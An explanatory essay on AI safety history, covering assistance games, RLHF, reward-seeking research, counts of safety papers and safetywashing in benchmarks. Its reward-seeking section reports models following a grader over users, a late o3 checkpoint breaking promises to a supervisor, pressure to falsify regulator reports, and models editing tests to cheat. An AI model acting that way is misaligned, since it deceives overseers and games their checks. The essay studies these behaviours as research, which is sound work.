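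The experiment answers much of the objection about scale but provides less evidence about safety. The practice houses and the test houses came from the same collection, so the assistant began with roughly the right beliefs about what people might want, and Carey's problem hardly arose. A grid of blocks also described the player's goal completely. The team didn't test whether the assistant would accept being switched off. They also didn't compare it with full learning from human feedback, the method companies use to train chatbots, because they thought that method would be hard to apply to this game.

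### Why companies have not adopted it

Laidlaw and colleagues leave language models to future work. They suggest a game in which one model plays a user with a hidden task, the assistant tries to help, and another model judges whether the assistant completed the task. For programming, hidden tests could replace the judging model. The assistant would gain nothing by fooling the user, and it would have a reason to ask questions when a request was unclear.

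Researchers have begun to develop this approach. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts assistance games to language-model agents that can ask users what they mean, and tests them on simulated users. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) continues the theoretical work. Neither paper shows a company training its main models this way. Russell admitted in the 2024 talk that nobody could yet tell people to throw away ChatGPT and buy an assistance-game system instead.

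The main reason assistance games did not spread more widely is probably that companies had an easier method that already worked on language models. Assistance games also lacked a demanding shared test of the kind that had helped other approaches spread. Laidlaw and colleagues offered their Minecraft game as one in 2025, but by then companies had built their products and training methods around human feedback.

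Language models also made Russell's original warning look less apt. They learn from vast amounts of human writing, so a chatbot asked to plan a coffee run is unlikely to propose attacking the other customers. Russell replied in 2024 that imitation creates a different danger, because a model that learns to imitate people may acquire human goals and pursue them for itself. His example was chatbots that tried to persuade users to marry them. Those chatbots may have had such goals, but a model could also produce the same messages by copying a familiar kind of story, without having any lasting goal. The older warning still applies to post-training, where reinforcement learning rewards a model for meeting an objective its developers chose.

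The assistance game might have appeared without Russell's campaign. Laidlaw and colleagues also credit Alan Fern and others, who published a similar model in 2014, before the open letter, in which a digital assistant doesn't know its user's goal. The analysis of off switches owes more to the concern with safety, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set out to study control. So the new priority probably changed which questions a group of researchers asked, but there is little sign that it changed the design of the systems most people use.

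### What Russell says now

In autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed it was deceptive. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. The Ukrainian site InternetUA, in *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), reports from the same interview that Russell regrets introducing the term "alignment" in 2014, because it leads people to think that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what we want. He considers such a machine unattainable. This is consistent with the earlier theory, in which the machine defers because it doesn't know what we want. A month later, Daily Baltic reported that Russell was still proposing machines that remain uncertain about their goals, and was criticising chatbots that learn to please their users.

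Russell now puts much of the responsibility on governments. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted him calling it a "total dereliction of duty" for governments to let companies play Russian roulette with everyone on earth. In the autumn interview, he criticised a proposal by Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development and called instead for compulsory certification before release, as for passenger aircraft.

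In his 2024 talk, Russell describes a rule that would require developers to show with high confidence that a system won't cross certain red lines, such as copying itself without permission or helping terrorists build biological weapons. Companies object that they can't give such assurances about their current systems. Russell answers that this results from the technology they chose, and that they could choose another. If governments enforced such a rule, companies would have to change their designs even if most researchers never accepted Russell's definition of AI.

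## Learning from human feedback, a safety method that became a product

While Russell's group was working on assistance games, other safety researchers tried a simpler way to teach a machine what people want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's outputs, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second one scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind made this work with neural networks in 2017, and five years later OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. RLHF is probably the clearest case of a safety agenda changing what companies built. People dispute whether it made AI safer, because it also made language models much easier to sell.

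### A backflip learned from 900 comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues started from the same safety worry as Russell, that a machine may pursue a badly specified objective. They cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which two of them had helped to write, and described their method as a special case of the assistance game, one where the human can only state preferences.

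People can often recognise good behaviour that they can't define or demonstrate. The team therefore showed contractors two video clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. Each choice took three to five seconds. A neural network called the reward model learned to predict these choices, and the agent learned by trial and error to earn high scores from it. The agent never received the task's real score.

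On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the real score. Results on Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, but in the racing game Enduro, human feedback beat a standard algorithm that had the real score, because people gave the agent credit for any progress towards overtaking.

The team then tried to teach behaviour that had no existing score. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright each time, using 900 comparisons that they made themselves in under an hour.

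The basic idea was older. Alan Fern, who later published an early version of the assistance game, had co-written a 2012 paper on learning from comparisons, but its experiments used simulated judges. The 2017 team's main contribution was to make human feedback cheap enough for large neural networks. People had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did. For an Atari game, five hours of labelling at the American minimum wage cost about $36, and computing cost about $25.

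### From comparisons to a trained model

For a chatbot, the process has three steps:

1. **Collect comparisons.** The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and people choose the better one.
2. **Fit a reward model.** This model gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the scores until they predict people's choices.
3. **Train the chatbot.** Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

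The second step uses a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings. If the reward model gives answer A the score *r*ᴬ and answer B the score *r*ᴮ, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = e^(*r*ᴬ) / (e^(*r*ᴬ) + e^(*r*ᴮ))

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. Answer A gives clear steps and scores 2, while answer B is vague and scores 1. The formula gives the probability that a person will choose A as 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. If nine out of ten people choose A, this prediction is too low, and training will push the scores apart until the gap is about 2.2, where the formula gives 90%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result as 2 and 1.

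People also make careless choices, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. This capped the predicted probability of any choice at 95%. Without the cap, a single wrong click on an obvious case could badly distort the scores.

The third step includes a penalty because a reward model is reliable only for outputs similar to those people have compared. In one 2017 experiment, the team collected all its comparisons at the start of training. An agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so its rallies went on forever. To prevent this, the team kept collecting comparisons as the agent changed.

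When OpenAI applied the method to language, it also subtracted a penalty from the score:

total reward = *r* − β ln(*p*ₙₑw / *p*ₒₗd)

Here *p*ₒₗd is the probability that the original model would have given this answer, *p*ₙₑw is the probability now, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For example, the reward model might overrate a gushing answer, scoring it 3. If the original model would have given that answer one time in 1,000 and the new model gives it one time in ten, the ratio is 100 and its logarithm is 4.6. With β at 0.5, the penalty is 2.3, leaving a total of 0.7. A plain answer that scores 1.5 and is as likely as before has no penalty, so training favours it. If β were too small, the model would learn to exploit the reward model's mistake.

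### From summaries to ChatGPT

From the beginning, Christiano wanted to use the method on language models, but an early prototype in 2017 looked unpromising. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, built a larger team that finished its first language model project in 2019.

In 2020 the team, by then under Christiano, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Contractors compared pairs of summaries of the same post. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion weights to those written by the posts' authors 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the authors' summaries, the figure was 43%. When the team weakened the penalty, the reward model's scores kept rising, but past a certain point people liked the summaries less.

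Other OpenAI staff then worked on using the method in products. GPT-3, the company's main language model, had learned to continue text, so it might respond to a request by writing more requests like it. To train InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, about 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's own, mostly in response to requests from OpenAI's customers. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when the researchers included examples of good answers in GPT-3's requests. People even preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the full GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

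InstructGPT lost some accuracy on standard language tests, an alignment tax that the team reduced by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the last stage of training. But customers gained overall, as Android's programmers did when they switched to Rust. Even a company that cared nothing about safety would have wanted a method that made a small model more useful than one over a hundred times its size.

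OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way, using conversations, and released it on 30 November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, and could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster.

### Whether the method sped up the race

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano (2023) defended RLHF research in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. Some people in the safety community thought the research had done more harm than good because it made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano replied that the method was not yet very important to companies' income, and that other techniques could have fixed many of the same problems. His "wild guess" was that all his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, including early training of language models, had brought powerful AI forward by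 a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, disagreed in the comments. He thought human feedback was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He compared its effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a great deal since GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was built for conversation and easy to try, at a time when few people had noticed how good language models had become.

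Christiano and Habryka were closer than they first appeared once they compared numbers. Habryka put total investment in AI for 2023 at $200–500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would add 2–5%, a figure Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka estimated eight to sixteen. Habryka expected the extra money to go more directly into building advanced AI than most investment does. Apart from timing, he also worried that Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the smaller labs and would make regulation harder.

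Both men were guessing and had no way to check. Christiano's estimate of a few days covers his own contribution, while Habryka's covers a whole product, so the two aren't directly comparable. If human feedback accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's effect, as Habryka believed, his figures imply that the method itself took away at least four to eight weeks. That loss matters if safety researchers badly need the time, but it is small compared with the five years between the backflip and ChatGPT.

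The safety gains are no easier to measure. Christiano recalled that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they weren't interested in what might go wrong with it. Once the method worked, researchers could study its failures in real systems and build on it. Irving, for example, hoped to have AI systems debate each other so that a person could judge answers too difficult to check unaided.

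Critics replied that the method hides problems, because it trains a model to avoid whatever looks bad to people, and some harmful behaviour looks fine. Christiano accepted that the method could hide problems but pointed out that researchers can still train models without it. He also doubted that companies would have looked for a deeper solution without it, since they could have covered up the same faults with cruder fixes.

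He conceded more to another objection. Most follow-up research, including debate, didn't work well on models of GPT-3's size. He had expected interesting results from models about a hundred times smaller than the research turned out to need. Safety researchers could therefore have let others develop human feedback when it became profitable and spent those years on something else.

### What would have taken its place

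The most likely substitute was imitation, in which OpenAI would have paid people to write good conversations and trained a model to copy them, as it did in the first stage of InstructGPT. Christiano thought a chatbot made this way would have had a very similar effect on the world. He had seen comparisons between an OpenAI model tuned on good examples and one tuned with human feedback, and considered the difference modest.

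OpenAI's own experiments suggest that the difference was sometimes large. In the summarisation project, a model trained on human feedback did much better than one ten times its size trained by imitation. Habryka also argued that average quality matters less to a company than how rarely its product says something outrageous. His evidence was the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, which became notorious for hostile replies. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without human feedback, and Habryka concluded that human feedback made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. Christiano thought Microsoft had done a poor job, because the chatbot repeated itself in ways that earlier models trained by imitation didn't. This one case can't settle the question, because outsiders could only guess how the chatbot was trained.

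Even if imitation was a poor substitute, someone else might have developed human feedback. Christiano never doubted it. He believed that John Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, would have done "this or something else equally good", because Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning. Habryka replied that Schulman was partly motivated by safety. A better test would be a lab with no connection to the original researchers, but Habryka knew of none that had built its own system for human feedback before ChatGPT. Anthropic had one, but former OpenAI staff had founded the company. DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human feedback, two months before ChatGPT, but Irving had moved there from OpenAI, and DeepMind researchers had worked on the original paper.

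Habryka's observation is good evidence that safety researchers affected the timing. For five years the idea was public and cheap to try, and the groups that pursued it furthest included people who cared about safety. The observation is weaker evidence that they affected the eventual result. After InstructGPT, any company selling a language model had a strong reason to copy the method, and researchers had been publishing on learning from comparisons since at least 2012. Without the safety agenda, companies would probably have used imitation for longer and adopted human feedback perhaps a few years later.

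### Models that learn what the grader wants

Companies later kept the reinforcement learning but often replaced the human judgements with automatic checks. In programming and mathematics, they could reward a model whenever its code passed a set of tests or its answer matched a known solution, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Unlike human judgements, these checks aren't affected by fatigue or by how confident an answer sounds. But a model can still learn to pass them without doing what its developers intended.

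In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research. They call whatever scores a model's outputs its grader, and a model is reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. In one of their examples, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

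Reward-seeking is usually hard to detect. If the grader rewards honesty, a model that values honesty and a model that wants a high score will both tell the truth. The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain style of code and that users prefer the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. If *f* is the style, the measure is

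grader gap = rate of *f* when the grader likes it and users don't − rate of *f* when users like it and the grader doesn't

A model that always followed the grader would score 100 percentage points, and one that always followed users would score −100. The comparison with users is necessary because a helpful model that learned only the grader's preferences might infer that users shared them. The documents described preferences but never showed an AI acting on them, so the model couldn't copy the behavior from them.

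The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), applies this test to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in one long reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided with the grader more often, whether the alternative was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents set two of those three against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training.

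The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
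|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. The bigger change is the fall to 9%, which suggests that the late version could behave honestly and did so mostly when it thought honesty would score well. The same pattern appeared in a second test that pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

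Developers normally respond to bad behaviour by penalising it in training. A reward-seeking model might learn only that graders dislike that behaviour in that situation, and behave differently when it thinks nobody is grading. High scores on safety tests would also be weaker evidence that the model is safe, since it would be trying to score well on those too.

Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models whose habits they already knew. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one style choice, the first model's average grader gap rose from 33 points before this training to 86 after it. The second model's gap rose only from 2 to 15, which fitted Redwood's impression that this model had absorbed the training less deeply.

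The evidence that ordinary training has this effect is weaker, because it comes from a single run of a single family of models. The rise was clear on short programming problems and on the promise test but mixed on some longer tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. That was a course project, and Højmark and colleagues had warned that a failure to find reward-seeking could just mean that the documents hadn't worked. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking models.

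The experiment also does not show that human feedback was to blame, because the o3 run aimed at capability and the invented documents described an automatic code grader. Both methods train a model to raise a score that only partly captures what people want. The endless Pong rallies and the overrated summaries were early, harmless results of the same weakness. Those agents had no knowledge that a grader existed, whereas a model trained on text about AI training can infer what its grader probably checks.

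### Why varied training might make it worse

A model could learn a separate trick for each kind of task, or it could learn a general habit of working out what the grader wants and doing it. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to suggest that the general habit becomes more likely as training becomes more diverse. If a developer runs 10,000 practice attempts on one kind of task, the trick for that task and the general habit can both get 10,000 attempts' worth of practice. If the developer divides those attempts evenly among 100 kinds of task, each trick gets only 100, while the general habit still gets 10,000.

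In the model, the habit can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, if training is varied enough. Each time its starting probability falls by a factor of ten, the variety needed grows by roughly the same multiple.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces "Trait Selection Decomposition", a more general framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. The paper also predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, including reward-seeking. If this is right, developers face a trade-off, because varied training is also how they make a model useful for many kinds of work. The framework is meant to find the pressures responsible, so that developers can change the training itself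 instead of penalising each unwanted behaviour as it appears.

Companies have less reason to adopt such a remedy than they had to adopt human feedback, because customers are much less likely to notice whether a model is honest for the right reason than to notice a better product. Christiano and Irving saw human feedback as a first step towards methods for supervising systems that people can't easily judge. Companies adopted it quickly because it made their products better in ways customers could see at once, but the later steps offered no such immediate benefit. Where automatic tests worked better than human judgements for training models to program, companies used the tests.

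## The growth of safety papers since 2019 and what it changed

A few small teams developed learning from human feedback at a time when hardly anyone at the main AI conferences published on safety. By 2026, about one accepted paper in twelve was about safety. Researchers now give safety more attention, but it is harder to show that this changed AI systems. About half of the common safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is, and when one conference required every author to write about possible harms, few papers changed. However, one large branch of safety research has begun to produce tools that a company uses every day.

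### Counting the papers

One team had a language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It classified nine papers from 2019 as AI safety (0.3% of that year's total) and 999 from 2026 (8.3%). The 2026 figures cover only ICLR and ICML.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) applied a similar method to 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including some on language technology and AI ethics. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), overtaking ethics papers, which stayed between 5% and 7% throughout.

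These two counts are closer than they look, because the first starts a year earlier and ends a year later. The ethics conferences don't explain the gap, since Silva's figure for 2025 is still 6.4% without them. But both counts used DeepSeek language models and almost the same categories, so they may share mistakes. When Silva repeated part of the work with a model from another family, the two models' labels matched 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics, but only 85% of the time on whether that was one of the paper's main goals.

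ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* gives an older estimate, based on a large database of scientific articles, of about 30,000 AI safety articles between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research.

| Papers covered | Years | What counted as safety | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55,794 at three conferences | 2019–2026 | Mainly risks from advanced models | 0.3% rising to 8.3% |
| 69,290 at ten conferences | 2020–2025 | Mainly risks from advanced models | 0.5% rising to 6.4% |
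| About 1.5 million AI articles | 2017–2022 | Also fairness, explainability and data poisoning | 2% over the whole period |

ETO found many more safety articles because it used a much wider definition. Their share was still small because ETO compared them with everything written about AI, including much applied work that would never appear at a leading conference.

The definition of safety can change the count even when two teams look at the same papers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, counted robustness and explainability as safety. Silva put most of that work, including research on making image classifiers harder to fool, in a separate category for reliability. When Silva matched the two datasets, only 27% of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety kept that label. Silva classified another 31% as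 reliability research and 32% as ordinary machine learning.

### Why the papers multiplied

Many researchers said they wanted more work on safety well before they published any. In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). They found that 68% thought the field should prioritise safety more than it did, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016.

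The difference in how the surveys defined safety research may explain much of the rise. The 2016 survey defined it as work aimed mainly at reducing risk, beyond what more capable systems would achieve anyway. This is close to the idea of differential progress. The 2019 survey described it as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at doing what their operators intend. An engineer who only wants a self-driving car to work in the rain could support the second kind of research without being interested in the first. Also, only 17% of the researchers Zhang and colleagues contacted took part.

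Whatever the true level of support, respondents could express it without doing any safety research. In the year when two-thirds of them wanted more priority for safety, the three big conferences accepted nine papers on it. The sharpest increase came much later. Silva counted 160 safety papers in 2023 and 580 in 2024, the second year after ChatGPT's release.

The topics changed as well. In 2020, more than half of Silva's safety papers were about understanding how models work. By 2025, 60% were about attacking models, defending or restraining them, or testing them for dangerous behaviour. Chatbots had given researchers something new to study, and anyone could try to make one misbehave. The timing fits the view that research follows working systems. Earlier opinion may have made researchers more willing to take up the subject once they had such systems, but it hadn't been enough by itself.

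Most of the growth also came from outside the organisations that specialise in safety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a link to a safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the counting team could obtain had one. If these newcomers are working on new problems, safety has started to become a norm of the field. But some may have given existing research a more fashionable name. Neither count can separate new work from relabelled work, because an author who relabels a paper will put the new label in the abstract.

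The newcomers have concentrated on a few topics. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, accounts for 35% of Silva's 2,182 safety papers. Another 19% are on red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and 18% are on training models to behave as intended. Only 28 papers are mainly about biological risk, deception by models, tests for dangerous abilities or control of untrustworthy models. Researchers on those topics often publish company reports, preprints or blog posts instead of conference papers, so this count understates their work. Even so, the growth has been weakest on the catastrophic risks that many safety organisations say they care about most.

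### The Singapore lists

Governments and researchers have tried to agree on what safety research should cover. On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Chinese universities and several government institutes. Stuart Russell helped plan the meeting. The organisers circulated a draft list of research problems, revised it after several rounds of comments and published it as the *Singapore Consensus* (2025).

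The list has three parts: assessing a system's risks, building it to be trustworthy, and monitoring and correcting it once it is in use. It covers technical research on general-purpose AI and leaves out policy. It also identifies work that rivals could share without losing much advantage, such as ways of measuring risk, as Boeing and Airbus already do with information about aviation safety.

A second meeting, in May 2026, added a fourth part on preparing society for failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough. The revised list puts more emphasis on models that recognise when someone is testing them, models with public weights, and AI systems that companies use to supervise other AI systems. A companion document sets out ten principles for managing agents. One is to give an agent no more access than its task requires, which would have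 prevented several of the 2026 file deletions.

The lists can show where experts think the gaps are. Both versions list loss of control separately, for instance, although very few conference papers address it. The lists don't commit anyone to fund or do the work, and it is too early to see whether they have changed what conference papers cover.

The participants in 2026 also concluded that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, but developers had not used them. The revised list calls for stronger incentives and accountability. This is evidence against the view that research priorities are the main obstacle to safer AI. If a company has ignored a method that works, another paper probably won't help unless it makes the method much cheaper.

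### Whether safety tests measure safety

Even companies that use safety research may be measuring the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether scores on safety benchmarks rise just because models become more capable. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety gains. The team included Hendrycks and Mazeika, who had earlier asked safety researchers for differential progress.

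Their method has three steps:

1. **Collect scores.** They made a table, or matrix, with 26 chat models as the rows and 12 tests of general ability as the columns, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each column so that its average was 0 and its variance, a measure of spread, was 1.
2. **Combine them into one capability score.** They gave each test a weight and added up each model's weighted scores. The weights came from the first principal component, which is the combination that spreads the models out as much as possible.
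3. **Compare with a safety test.** They ranked the models by capability and by safety score, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched.

If there are two ability tests and models' scores on them tend to rise and fall together, the second step gives each test a weight of about 0.71. A model one standard deviation above average on both tests gets a capability score of 1.41, and a model one above on the first and one below on the second gets 0. With the real tests, this single score captured 71% of the variation in chat models' test scores, because a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

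For the third step they used Spearman's rank correlation. If no two models tie, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1, or 100%, means that the rankings are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other. Here are two invented safety tests with five models, where rank 1 is the most capable or the safest:

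| Model | Capability rank | Rank on test A | Rank on test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| W | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| X | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Y | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 1 |

For test A, the squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. For test B, they add up to 36, and the correlation is −80%. A company could expect to improve its score on test A just by training a larger model, but that would probably worsen its score on test B.

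To judge what counts as a high correlation, Ren and colleagues compared the ability tests with one another and found an average correlation of 67.5%. They call anything below 40% low. Around half of the safety tests they examined correlated highly with ability.

| What the model has to do | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about long passages (used in research on supervising stronger models) | QuALITY | 88.8% |
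| Recognise ordinary moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoid common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Give answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treat groups alike in decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resist human-written jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round its safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Avoid seeking power in text adventures | MACHIAVELLI | −46.1% |
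| Avoid repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lack knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

The MT-Bench result is directly relevant to learning from human feedback. MT-Bench has 80 conversations, and a language model grades the answers by what people are likely to prefer. People prefer answers from more capable models, so the score can rise without any change in whether a model would deceive its users or resist correction. Many researchers still treat a high score as a sign of alignment.

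On the measures at the bottom of the table, more capable models did worse. They flattered users more and had more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Safety researchers who work on those problems are clearly doing something that scaling up models doesn't.

Two measures of the same property can also give opposite results. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. A model that always gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that always gives 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. A popular measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In its simplest form, it gives the first model 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 and the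 second 0.09, where lower is better. The second model looks better calibrated only because it is right more often. Across real chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

Safetywashing can happen without anyone lying. Ren and colleagues suggest that people tend to accept whatever a safety team publishes as safety research, and that applicants describe ordinary work in terms that appeal to safety funders. Companies also like to report numbers that improve. For example, Google DeepMind used one part of a social bias test as a safety measure, although the test's makers had included that part only as a comparison. Scores on that part had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

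### Objections to using correlation

The method has drawn some good criticism, mostly in the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary the team posted on LessWrong. One reader, shash42, objected that the correlations describe the history of AI and not the tests themselves. Newer models tend to be more capable, and their makers have had more safety research to draw on, so a safety score could rise alongside capability because safety work succeeded. The reader added that if companies started removing knowledge of weapons from their best models, the strong negative correlation for the test of that knowledge would turn positive. Anyone could also change a correlation by choosing which models to include.

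One of the team, adamk, agreed that a correlation doesn't prove that capability caused the improvement, and recommended comparing only models that had similar training. The paper has some evidence of this kind from base models, which haven't been through the stage where companies do most of their safety work. Among these models, the correlation was still 64.2% for MT-Bench and 69.7% for TruthfulQA. This is a fairly strong answer to the objection for those two tests, but it doesn't settle the question for the others.

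Another reader, nostalgebraist, pointed out that correlation ignores the size of a change. If each more capable model scored a tenth of a point higher on a safety test, the correlation would be perfect, but no company could advertise such a small gain. A real safety method that added ten points would stand out. Again, adamk largely agreed. A better check would measure both how closely a score follows capability and how much the score changes.

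The models all date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than today's, so the exact percentages may no longer hold. adamk and colleagues note that TruthfulQA seemed less tied to capability among weaker models, and they expected other tests to change too. The figures are most useful as a reason to run the same check on each new test. They don't imply that truthfulness is unimportant, but if scale makes models more truthful anyway, safety researchers can do more good elsewhere.

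### A rule for every author

In 2020 NeurIPS tried to change what its authors thought about by requiring every paper, whatever its subject, to include a statement of its possible effects on society, both good and bad. The conference received over 9,000 submissions that year. Reviewers could flag papers for ethical concerns, and flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a group of ethics advisers.

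*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that the advisers received 13 papers. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their statements or removed problematic data. These are the clearest cases of the new process changing anything, at about one submission in 800.

Most authors complied. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, and 10% of authors in effect declined to write one. Among theorists, 25% did so, which is understandable, since someone who proves a theorem about optimisation may not know who will use it. The statements used words for positive effects more often than words for negative ones, though the researchers call this a crude measure.

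The longest statement, at 4,337 words, accompanied OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. OpenAI's researchers had thought seriously about harm, but this didn't require them to do anything differently, and the company went on to develop the model into products.

*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) examined 300 of the statements more closely. Of these, 24% mentioned bias, 21% robustness or reliability, and 19% privacy. Some researchers left out negative effects. But only two of the 100 highly cited papers that Birhane and colleagues studied had mentioned negative impacts, so the rule evidently got far more people to write about harm.

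It is unclear how seriously researchers took the broader impact statement. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers. The vast majority of those who had submitted a paper had spent less than two hours on the statement, and more than three-quarters of them thought reviewers ignored it. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others said the requirement had made them reflect on their work. The sample was small and anyone could answer, so people with strong feelings may be overrepresented.

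None of these studies found a research project that changed because of the rule. Ashurst and colleagues looked for four possible benefits: anticipating harm, acting on it, reflecting on it and coordinating with others. They found evidence only of reflection and coordination. That doesn't prove that nobody acted, because a researcher who abandoned a harmful project would have had no paper to submit and no statement to study. But researchers usually write the statement when the work is finished and hard to change, so in this respect the rule resembled add-on safety.

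NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021, after authors asked for more guidance and flexibility. The checklist asked, among other things, whether authors had discussed possible negative effects. The 2024 version, which *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reproduces, tells authors to point out any direct path to harm. For example, someone who improves an image generator could mention that it might help people make deepfakes. The version attached to a fusion research paper, *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (2026), states that the conference will reject any paper without a checklist, but answering "no" to a question is generally not a reason for rejection.

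A checklist like this is easy to fill in carelessly. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) studied 73,922 answers from EMNLP 2025, a language-technology conference whose checklist is partly based on the NeurIPS one. It found that 53% of authors dismissed the possible risks or social effects of their work, and that 45% of explanations for "no" answers were poor, often because they were very short or missing.

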